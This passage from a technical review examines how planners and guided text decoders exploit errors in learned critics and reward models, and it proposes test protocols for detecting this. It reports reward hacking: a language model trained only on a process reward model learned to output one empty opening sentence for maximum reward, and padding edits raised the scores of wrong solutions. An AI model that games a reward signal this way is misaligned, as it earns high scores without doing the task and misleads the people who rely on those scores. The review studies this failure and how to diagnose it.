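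They also measured each algorithm's accuracy in two ways. *Dynamics error* is the squared error of the predicted states over three steps. *Unroll error* is the absolute difference between the planner's score for a sequence of actions and its true value, so it includes the critic's error. To find the true values, they reset the simulator to 50 points along a trained agent's path and let the agent finish the episode 100 times from each.

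MR.Q was at least as accurate as TD-MPC2 by these measures. Its dynamics error was lower on 13 of the 17 tasks, and its unroll error was lower on 11. Yet search made MR.Q worse on 16 tasks. Search improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of the 12 Control Suite tasks and made it worse on four of the five Gym tasks. The table gives five examples, with MR.Q's figure first in each pair.

| Task | Dynamics error (× 10⁻⁵) | Unroll error | Change in MR.Q's score with search | Change in TD-MPC2's score with search |
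|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-stand | 2.5 / 21.2 | 3.1 / 33.9 | −28 | +236 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5.3 / 3.4 | 4.0 / 41.2 | −757 | +234 |
| Dog-stand | 8.6 / 4.4 | 15.5 / 3.7 | −238 | −349 |
| Ant (Gym) | 4.8 / 11.5 | 137 / 539 | +166 | −1,901 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 5.4 / 15.9 | 208 / 60 | −8,395 | +6,502 |

Control Suite scores range from 0 to 1,000, so the drop in score on humanoid-stand is most of the possible range. TD-MPC2 gained from search even though its unroll error on that task was ten times as large as MR.Q's.

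With search, MR.Q's average score across the Gym tasks fell from 1.46 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the level of TD3, an older algorithm. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, it fell from 6,039 points to 169. The Control Suite average fell less, from 0.84 to 0.65. But search raised the average from 0.31 to 0.38 on a further set of tasks with a humanoid robot that has hands.

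Absolute error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but a planner that picks the highest score exploits only overestimates. Chang and colleagues therefore also measured each critic's signed error, as a percentage of the return the agent obtained. The signed error matched the effects of search much better. With search, MR.Q's critic overestimated returns on nearly every task, and the overestimate was smallest on Ant, the one task where search helped. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated less overall, but its overestimates were high on dog-stand, Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d, the five tasks where search made TD-MPC2 worse.

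Search can affect performance both during training and afterwards, and the MR.Q comparison combines the two effects because the planner chose the actions in both the training data and the final test. Chang and colleagues trace the overestimates to a mismatch between the training data and the policy the critic learns to evaluate. Turning search off in a trained agent isolates its effect at test time. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) did this on eight Control Suite tasks. TD-MPC2 averaged 657 with search and 367 without it. BMPC, a variant whose policy network learns to imitate the planner, averaged 711 with search and 706 without it. On eight robot-arm tasks, BMPC's success rate was 0.58 with search and 0.83 without it, though these rates are rough because each task had only three training runs. The benefit of search therefore depends partly on how well the agent acts without it.

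The comparison after training is the closer analogy for a text generator with a fixed critic, because adding guidance after training does not change the critic and so cannot cause the mismatch that arose while MR.Q was training.

### Model error or critic error

Chang and colleagues' results point to the critic as a major cause of failures in learned planning. Their planner looks only three steps ahead, so errors in the dynamics model have little time to build up, and the critic can contribute nearly all of a plan's score. The older explanation was compounding model error, in which a small mistake in the first predicted state makes the second prediction worse, and after many steps the predicted states bear little resemblance to the real ones. The remedy would then be a more accurate dynamics model.

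Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, had already found large critic errors in TD-MPC2. They compared the critic's predictions with the policy network's average return over 100 episodes. The overestimate was 15% for a simple hopping robot, 231% for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% for two tasks for a humanoid with hands. Chang and colleagues instead compared the predictions with the planner's return, which is often higher, and found that the critic can overestimate even that.

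Lin and colleagues also derived a limit on how far such a planner can fall short of the best policy. The limit is a sum of separate terms for errors in the dynamics model, the planner's optimisation and the critic, so a perfect dynamics model removes only one of the three. Planning H steps ahead is guaranteed to reduce the dependence on the critic to at most γᴴ⁻¹ times what it would be if single actions were chosen by the critic alone. With three steps and γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%.

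This makes the control results more relevant to text generators, which usually have exact transitions but still depend on a critic.

However, the comparison does not show that the dynamics model is free of exploitable errors. Chang and colleagues measured its error along the paths that trained agents took, but the planner also considers many sequences that no agent would follow. Lutter and colleagues' ball-and-cup model was also accurate on ordinary sequences and failed only under planning. Their planner looked between 19 and 125 steps ahead without a critic. Errors in the dynamics model seem likely to matter more in long plans and errors in the critic more in short ones, but neither experiment varied both.

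The link between overestimation and harm is also a correlation across tasks. Part of it may arise because the error is calculated as a percentage of what the agent earns, so poor performance can itself produce a large overestimate. If a critic predicts 100, its estimate is 11% too high when the agent earns 90, but 233% too high when the agent earns only 30 for an unrelated reason, such as poor exploration.

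Spieler and Behnke's results give two more reasons for caution. On a simulated dog-running task, the estimates from TD-MPC2's critic were too high early in training but too low by the end, and they suggest the cause may be more complex than systematic overestimation. On the same task, BMPC's episodes with larger critic errors had lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.66 under TD-MPC2's planner and −0.74 when the policy network acted alone. The correlation was at least as strong without search, so it is not by itself a sign of exploitation.

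Changing the critic gives better evidence that overestimation contributes to the failure of search. When Chang and colleagues scored each plan with the lowest estimate from ten critics, overestimation fell and search became useful, although they also changed a few other settings. All of this evidence comes from simulated robots with continuous motor commands, and from critics that learn partly from their own estimates. Language models choose among discrete tokens, and many text critics learn only from finished answers, so the size of the effect may be quite different in text generation.

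### A short test protocol

These experiments suggest five steps for testing a planner.

1. **Vary the strength of search.** Keep the trained models fixed, run the agent without search and then with increasingly intensive search, and plot predicted and true return together. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) does this within a single search by carrying out the plan after every round of optimisation. In both of its tasks, the predicted cost of the plan kept falling while the true cost stalled or rose. Success over a whole episode can hide this, because an agent that plans again at every step may recover from a bad plan.

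2. **Repeat the test with a perfect scorer, if the simulator can supply one.** Search can also fail because it proposes poor candidates or too few good ones. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested simulated robots whose planners used rewards learned from preferences. With a learned scorer, more intensive search reduced the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, it maintained or improved the return on every task except hopping, so the loss on that task cannot all be due to the learned scorer.

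3. **Compare what the candidates cost with what selection recovers.** In the same experiments, randomly altering the plan of a policy trained by imitation usually reduced its true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and choosing the best-scoring alteration recovered only part of the loss. In the window task, the alterations cost 0.33 and selection recovered 0.7 to 1.0, which is why search helped there. A decoder that samples complete responses from its base model doesn't pay this cost, because an average candidate is as good as an unguided response.

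4. **Record the prediction at the moment of planning.** *Goodhart in the Planner* also found cases where the learned score of the finished episode fell along with the true return. It attributes them to plans that scored well when chosen but did not survive replanning. Someone who scored only finished episodes would see both numbers fall and could miss the earlier optimism. The gap at planning time also needs a baseline, either from a weaker search or from candidates that no search selected.

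5. **Look at the chosen plans.** A video of a ball passing through a cup identifies the fault more quickly than an average error does. This matters most where standard checks look good. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, checks on held-out data gave no warning that search would reduce the return.

A small gap needs careful reporting. Spieler and Behnke found one for a planner that improves a handful of candidate plans by gradient ascent. They tested it on a single task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, with three training runs and ten episodes for each. Their conclusion was appropriately cautious given this evidence, saying only that the policy "may not exploit the learned model". They suggested short predictions and frequent replanning as the reason, and noted that models of other tasks might be less accurate. They also gave the spread across runs, and *Successive Convexification in Learned World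 Models for Safe Offline Planning* gives 95% intervals for each planner's gap. Such figures make it easier to tell a small gap from an imprecise measurement.

Tests should report the return alongside the gap, because a small gap does not guarantee good performance. On the dog-running task, a version of TD-MPC2 trained without search had small critic errors but performed worse than the version trained with it, apparently because it had never reached the states with high rewards. An average over a small number of episodes can also miss rare large gaps. If none of 30 independent episodes shows a large gap, the true rate of such episodes could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Episodes from the same training run are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

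## Testing for exploitation in guided decoding

The search-strength test for control planners also works for a guided decoder, with the proxy score replacing the predicted return and the true reward replacing the obtained return. In mathematics and programming, a checker can supply the true reward. For open-ended text, it has to come from human judges or from a stronger reward model that stands in for them. The test also needs a comparison, at the same budget, with *repeated sampling*, which draws complete responses from the base model without guidance. This comparison is needed because a guided decoder may improve with a larger budget and still do worse than repeated sampling.

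The result can depend on whether the budget is counted in finished responses, tokens or calls to the critic, and on how success is measured. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one response is correct. It suits formal proofs and code with good tests, where a checker can pick out the right answer. A chatbot has to return a single response, so the accuracy of that response matters more than coverage.

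### Proxy score against true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plotted the curves that later work builds on. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences between pairs of responses. They then ran best-of-n, which draws n complete responses and returns the one that the small model scores highest. As n grew, this proxy score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

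The large model's score, measured as a gain over the base model, followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d² is the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, α sets how fast the gain first rises, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and the curve is very flat around the peak. If the peak is at n = 1,000, for example, 16 responses give 80% of the maximum gain, and 60,000 still give 91%. A sweep over n therefore has to span several orders of magnitude to find the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

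Larger reward models and more training data both improved the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger base model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. As Gao and colleagues point out, the eventual fall in true reward means that the small reward models' errors were not simply independent normal noise.

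Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the amount of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each. The highest true reward at any n grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

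Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain,

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence from the base model, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, allowing more divergence no longer raises the limit. The derivation assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalise to new responses, so the formula is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to its height.

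In both experiments the "true" reward came from another learned model, so the curves show where the two models' scores start to diverge. In the tests described earlier, Gui and colleagues used correct answers instead and rarely found a downturn with up to 32 responses.

### Guided search against unguided samples

Best-of-n scores only finished responses, while a guided decoder also uses the critic's scores to choose between partial responses at many steps, where an error can redirect everything that follows. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared best-of-n with beam search, a form of guided decoding, on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, using a PaLM 2 base model. Its process reward model learned from completions, so it is a critic in the sense used here. Beam search was well ahead of best-of-n at small budgets but often behind at large ones,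 up to 256 generations per problem. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew. On the next two it stayed ahead of best-of-n, and on the hardest neither method made much progress.

Some of the selected solutions showed the exploitation directly, ending in repetitive steps with little content or consisting of only one or two steps. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* found a similar pattern with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Beam search with a budget of 4 matched best-of-16, but beam search tended to do worse than best-of-n on easy problems, especially at large budgets.

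In these comparisons, the critic also picks the answer for best-of-n. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) removed the critic from the baseline. They tested a process reward model and the outcome value model, which Yu and Wang had helped to introduce. The base models were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The value models were trained on 50 sampled solutions per problem for GSM8K and 100 for MATH, and the process reward models on a public set of step labels.

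Yu and colleagues used the step-level beam search described earlier, keeping b partial solutions and generating eight continuations of each at every step. They compared the coverage of the search's b finished solutions with that of b independent samples, averaging over three runs.

On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by over 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. The lead was gone by the time each method produced 16 solutions, and at 32 the search trailed by about 5 points. Search with the value model ended about 10 points behind. On MATH, search with the value model fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32, while search with the process reward model trailed by nearly 30. The table gives the lead or deficit in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at each MATH difficulty level. For the last two columns, the training data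 excluded the level being tested.

| Critic | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, left out | Level 5, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
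| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

Search did worst on hard problems here, whereas *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found that it did worst on easy ones. The different baselines can explain this, since search is compared here with the coverage of repeated sampling and in that paper with best-of-n. On a hard problem, one correct answer among 32 samples is enough for coverage, but best-of-n succeeds only if the critic picks that answer. Beam search can therefore beat best-of-n on hard problems and still have much lower coverage than repeated sampling. For a system that returns one answer, search does less harm than the deficits in the table suggest.

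In another respect, these results understate the problem. Yu and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, but beam search wrote about eight times as many steps per solution. When the search guided by the value model fell behind on MATH, it had written roughly 32 solutions' worth of text, compared with 4 for the other method. With equal computation, its early lead would be smaller and its later deficit probably larger. Writing more candidates per step while keeping eight paths did not help, and sometimes lowered coverage. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recovered some of the loss by using the critic's uncertainty in the selection, which raised coverage by 4.2% at 32 solutions.

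Other sweeps found steady gains. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared scoring steps with a process reward model to scoring them by the base model's confidence in the text, measured by perplexity. With a width of k, the search generated k² candidates per step and kept k.

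| Base model | Confidence, k = 1 | Confidence, k = 4 | Reward model, k = 1 | Reward model, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The declines under confidence scoring are uncertain, since the standard errors at k = 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model judged partial answers to open-ended questions. Larger beams improved the results in every setting, but the search did worse than direct generation for one model on science questions. Neither sweep went beyond 20 candidates per step, and both used a single response as the baseline, which is much easier to beat than repeated sampling with the same compute.

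### Overrating, underrating and lost variety

Yu and colleagues attribute the falling advantage of search to the critic. They examined the problems that value-guided search failed to solve when it kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problem set, the search had valid candidates at some step and discarded them all.

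This does not yet show exploitation. Suppose a partial solution has a 50% chance of success. The search may discard it because the critic overrates dead ends, scoring them 0.7. The search may also discard it because the critic scores it 0.1 and the dead ends 0.15, which is mainly an underrating error. Lowering the scores of uncertain paths could correct the first error but might make the second worse.

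Search can also lose coverage by keeping paths that are too similar, even if the critic's scores are right on average. Suppose the critic scores one opening step at 0.6 and another at 0.5. The first opening always leads to the right answer in 60% of such problems and never does in the rest. The second always works in 50% of problems and never in the rest, independently of the first. If all 32 beams follow the first opening, coverage is 60%. If they split evenly between the two, coverage rises to 80%, although the expected share of correct solutions falls from 60% to 55%.

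To tell these faults apart, a developer can complete the kept and discarded paths many times and compare each path's success rate with the critic's score. In a second run, the developer can replace the critic's scores with the measured success rates.

| Fault | Kept paths | Discarded good paths | With measured success rates as scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrating | Scores well above success rates | Scores about right | Coverage recovers |
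| Underrating | Scores about right | Scores well below success rates | Coverage recovers |
| Lost variety | Scores about right | Scores about right | Coverage may still trail, and keeping the beams apart helps |

To indicate exploitation, the gaps have to be larger than the optimizer's curse would produce from unbiased noise alone. Beam search can also discard the best branch when the value function is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where this happens at any width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), where H is the length of the text in tokens. For 40 tokens, that is over 500,000 beams. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly uses separate error terms for paths lost during the search and for the choice among finished answers.

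Yu and colleagues did not compare scores with success rates, and their definition of a valid path is generous, since only one of 16 completions has to succeed. Suppose all 64 candidates for a MATH problem have a 1% chance of success. Each then has a 15% chance of counting as valid. Whichever eight the search keeps, there is a 28% chance that none of them counts as valid, while some of the others almost certainly do. Even a perfect critic would therefore often appear to have failed on very hard problems.

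Two of their other results are stronger evidence against the critic. In one, they gave the critic up to 256 candidates for the first step of the search. With more candidates, more problems had a valid first step available, but the share of problems for which the critic kept one barely rose, levelled off or fell. A critic that scored at random would do equally well with any number of candidates. Where the share fell, dead ends must have received a disproportionate number of the very highest scores, which points to overrating.

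The other result comes from replacing the critic's top eight paths with a weighted random draw. In the most random version, a path with a score of 1 had only about 11% more weight than a path with a score of 0. This nearly uniform draw kept a valid path more often than the top eight did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on each of the two left-out levels. Random draws are also more varied, which may explain some of the improvement.

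Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, compared a process reward model's scores with actual success rates. They took partial solutions of 1,000 tokens to 128 MATH problems and completed each one repeatedly to estimate its chance of success. The model consistently scored them above that chance. Their search method, particle filtering, randomly selects which partial solutions to continue, favouring those with high scores. They measured the variety of the partial solutions by the effective sample size, 1/Σw², where the w are the selection probabilities. Four partial solutions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9, about the same as two equally likely ones.

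Accuracy was higher when the effective sample size was higher. When Giannone and colleagues flattened the probabilities whenever variety dropped, the number of MATH problems solved rose from 77 to 85 out of 128 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 90 to 91 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Flattening also reduces reliance on the scores, so we can't tell from these results whether low variety or overrating was the main problem.

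An experiment by Hugging Face better isolates the effect of variety. In ordinary beam search, every remaining beam could descend from a single highly scored step. The alternative used the same critic but split the budget into independent subtrees and took the highest-scoring step within each, so the beams no longer competed with one another. It did worse than beam search at small budgets but better at large ones, which suggests that lost variety was part of the problem at large budgets.

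To look for overrating in individual answers, Dalal and colleagues examined 25 biology questions that a single sample answered correctly and a beam of width 4 got wrong under confidence scoring. The wrong solution always had the higher score. This confirms misranking, but a wider search selects for high scores whether or not it finds the right answer, so the test should also include cases where the wider beam corrected a mistake. Dalal and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that is easier to check, a small gap between the two highest scores. The gap was below 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections, so a little noise could have changed the choice. But a small gap can also mean that the two candidates are equally good.

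### Process reward models under optimisation

Developers usually judge process reward models by how accurately they find errors in existing solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this accuracy may not predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-n or search. Two studies from 2026 instead optimised text against process reward models and checked whether the answers were still correct.

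*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. It used a process reward model as the only source of reward and tracked answer accuracy separately. With Skywork's reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen's reward model gave each solution the score of its worst step, and this sentence contains nothing that could be wrong.

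Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork model was rewarding by having the trained model's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 after rephrasing. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on style. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because rephrasing would also preserve elaborate but wrong mathematics.

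The experiment shows that the reward can rise a long way without any gain in accuracy. Because no comparison run rewarded correct answers, it doesn't show that the reward model prevented the language model from learning. A small model might have made little progress on AIME with any reward. Training also changes which texts the model is likely to write, whereas a decoder can choose only among the base model's proposals. If the base model rarely opens with an empty sentence and stops, a decoder will rarely have the chance to pick that output.

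Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, edited finished solutions instead of training a model. They took correct GSM8K solutions, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and searched for additions that raised the score above the original's. An edit counted as an exploit only if the answer had become wrong and the score had risen. They used a quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example of each kind of edit rather than only the best overall. The search covered 25 kinds, made up of five types of edit at five sizes, and tried 45 edits per problem.

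On 107 solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had 44 exploits when the overall score was the average of the step scores, and one when it was the lowest step score. The largest score increase was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most exploits added plausible checking steps after the wrong answer. For example, if four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, adding four steps that score 0.95 raises the average from 0.75 to 0.85 but leaves the minimum at 0.3. A control experiment that used empty padding instead of convincing checks produced 47 exploits, so the added text didn't need to be deceptive.

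Several of the searches described above use only the latest step's score. In this example, that score would jump from 0.3 to 0.95. Shihab and Afrin did not test using only the latest score. A critic that accounts for the earlier error should give the added steps low scores.

Many of the exploits were small. About 17% of the problems had at least one, but only 4% had one that raised the score by more than 0.1. On harder problems from MATH, averaging produced 41 exploits, the largest of which raised the score by 0.232, while the minimum produced 19, the largest of which raised it by only 0.020. A second reward model, from RLHFlow, had hundreds of exploits, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. The number of exploits is therefore not very informative without their size. The minimum rule also doesn't prevent every exploit. Tiwari and colleagues used it with the same Qwen model, and their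 language model still learned to write an empty sentence.

These edits show that some wrong solutions score highly, but not how often a decoder would encounter them. A developer could check this by measuring how often the base model writes such padding by itself and how often the search selects it.

Shihab and Afrin also fine-tuned the Qwen model on the exploits and searched again on 54 problems outside the fine-tuning data. The number of problems with an exploit fell from 8 to between 2 and 4, depending on the run, but the largest increase fell only from 0.333 to about 0.2. They warn against treating the share of weaknesses repaired as a guarantee. In a simulation with 576 kinds of weakness of known size, repairing 96% of them still left one 62% as severe as the worst original weakness.

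## Choosing how far ahead to search and how often to consult the critic

Some of a critic's errors remain after every repair, so a developer also has to decide how much the search should depend on the critic. Control planners usually look only a few steps ahead, mainly because a learned dynamics model becomes less reliable the further it predicts. That reason doesn't apply to text generation, where transitions are exact. There, the developer has to decide how much text to generate before consulting the critic again.

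### Overfitting to a poor model

A planner's discount factor γ determines how far ahead it looks. Its *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that when a planner's model comes from limited data, planning with a smaller discount factor than the task's can earn more reward, even when that reward is measured with the task's discount factor.

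Their explanation is overfitting. At γ = 0, the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever the transition model predicts. As γ increases, more policies become optimal under some possible transition model. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies eventually qualify, provided the states differ in their highest immediate reward. With more policies to choose from, the planner is more likely to pick one that looks best only because of the model's errors.

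In terms of effective horizons, their limit on the lost reward is

loss ≤ R(H_task − H) + 2RH² √(ln(2SAP/q) / 2n)

Here R is the largest reward per step, and H_task and H are the effective horizons of the task and the planner. There are S states and A actions, and the model is estimated from n samples of each state-action pair. P is the number of policies that can be optimal at the planner's horizon, and q is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. For fixed P, the best H grows with √n, so doubling it takes four times as much data.

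Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a task discount of 0.99. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, averaging between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps in a task whose own horizon was 100. With so little data the formula is smallest at γ = 0, so it predicts the trend correctly but gives too short a horizon. Short planning also sacrificed little in these problems, because every action gave an immediate reward. Choosing the discount by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from training, came close to the best fixed value at every data size.

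### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains a policy on short predictions. MBPO picks states at random from the agent's past experience. From each one, it uses the dynamics model to predict what the current policy would do over the next k steps, and trains the policy on the result. Because every prediction starts from a real state, k can be 1 even in a task that lasts 1,000 steps.

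Their guarantee simplifies to

true return ≥ predicted return − [2R/(1 − γ)] × [γᵏ ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m]

where ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the current policy. The ε_π term shrinks as k grows, because longer rollouts depend less on the old policy's behaviour. The ε_m term grows by the same amount with every step. One more step therefore improves the guarantee only while γᵏ ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.10 or more.

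A developer can usually measure the model's error only on data from the old policy. If the guarantee uses that measurement, it must include a penalty of ε_m + 2ε_π for each model step, which is always larger than the amount by which the step can reduce the error. Following this version literally would mean never using the model, as Janner and colleagues acknowledge. They justified using it with an experiment in which models trained on more data lost accuracy more slowly as the policy changed.

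They also chose the rollout lengths by experiment. They used one-step rollouts on three of six simulated tasks and lengthened the rollouts during training on the others, up to 15 steps for a hopping robot and 25 for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. On the hopping task, one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. The four-legged robot took 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that the same learning algorithm reached in 3 million steps without a model.

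Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation and found that predicted returns tended to be lower than real ones, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. Short rollouts may not fully explain this, because MBPO also drew each predicted step from one of seven models, chosen at random.

Using the same horizon for every state is crude if the model is more accurate in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) presents a planner that learns to predict the accumulated model error around each state and sets its horizon accordingly. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) similarly modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt the rollouts to that estimate.

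### A safe horizon and a limit on random search

Bhamidipaty and colleagues derived a horizon directly from the model's accuracy in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the learned model gives to any outcome of a single step, over all states and actions. Let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. A reversal exceeds ε if the true model prefers one policy by more than ε while the learned model prefers the other by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists if the effective horizon is at most

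H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.0001 raises it to 101, so planning about ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, but δ is the model's error at the worst state and action. A model that is excellent almost everywhere and completely wrong in one place has a δ near 1, and a safe horizon of only about 2 steps at the same tolerance. A neural network's worst-case error is usually impossible to measure, so the formula is more useful for seeing how horizon and accuracy trade off than for choosing a horizon.

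Chang and colleagues give a reason for short plans that has nothing to do with model error. They imagine a chain of states with ten actions in each. One action moves the agent forward, the other nine lead to a dead end, and only the end of the chain pays a reward. A planner with a perfect dynamics model and a perfect critic draws 1,000 random sequences of n actions and keeps the best. The chance that at least one sequence contains only correct actions is

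1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)¹⁰⁰⁰

Suppose a planner has a perfect critic and ten actions to choose from in each state, and only one sequence of actions deserves a high score. If the planner draws 1,000 sequences uniformly at random, its chance of drawing that sequence is 0.63 when sequences are three actions long and about one in ten million when they are ten long. The critic can't help if the planner never draws the right sequence. An agent that used the same critic to compare the ten actions in each state would always choose correctly. Uniform random sampling is a harsh assumption because planners such as TD-MPC2 also take proposals from a policy network. But the number of possible sequences still grows exponentially with their length, and Chang and colleagues think this helps to explain why three-step plans are so common.

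### What changes when the plan is text

With exact transitions, δ and ε_m are both zero, so the safe horizon is infinite and each extra rollout step improves MBPO's guarantee.

A decoder can even continue a candidate to the end and check the result instead of relying on the critic's estimate. Suppose a critic gives a half-written program a 0.7 chance of success, but only 4 of 16 completions pass the tests. The measured rate of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the critic's estimate is almost certainly too high. But if the tests are reliable, the decoder already has four working programs and can return one of them. Complete rollouts are more useful for guiding the search when quality is a matter of degree. In that case, a reward model usually has to score the finished text, so the decoder still relies on a learned scorer but no longer has to predict how the text will end.

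The main drawback of looking further ahead is the computation it takes. For a 12,000-token response, testing one 4,000-token opening with 16 completions means writing another 128,000 tokens. Using fewer completions makes the estimates noisy, and then looking further ahead can still worsen the results. Jiang and colleagues found this in a tree search with an accurate simulator. They gave the search 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs and varied its depth up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and that depth increased with the number of runs.

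The rare-sequence problem is milder in text because a base model's proposals are much better than random. Suppose the model gets each step right half the time and can't recover from a mistake. If it writes 1,000 complete solutions, the chance that at least one is correct is 62% for a ten-step problem but practically zero for a 100-step problem. A decoder that draws ten candidates at every step and consults an exact critic would get all 100 steps right 91% of the time, while writing a hundredth as much text as the 1,000 complete solutions. This is a reason to consult an accurate critic often.

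A critic's inaccuracy is a reason to consult it less often, because errors in text generation accumulate with the number of choices that depend on its scores. If the critic discarded every good candidate in 1% of consultations, a good path would survive three consultations 97% of the time, but 700 consultations only 0.1% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the danger of short blocks, because choosing a poor 16-token block usually does less damage than choosing a poor 4,096-token block.

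Whether short blocks do harm depends on the kind of error in the critic's scores. Suppose a decoder compares two blocks of 4,096 tokens whose true chances of success differ by 0.2, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The decoder picks the better block 92% of the time, which raises the chance of success by 0.084 over a random pick. If the difference grows with the square root of the length, two blocks of 16 tokens differ by only 0.0125. The decoder then picks the better one 54% of the time and gains 0.0004 per choice, but it makes 256 such choices over the same length of text, for a total gain of about 0.11. Independent noise alone is therefore no reason to prefer long blocks.

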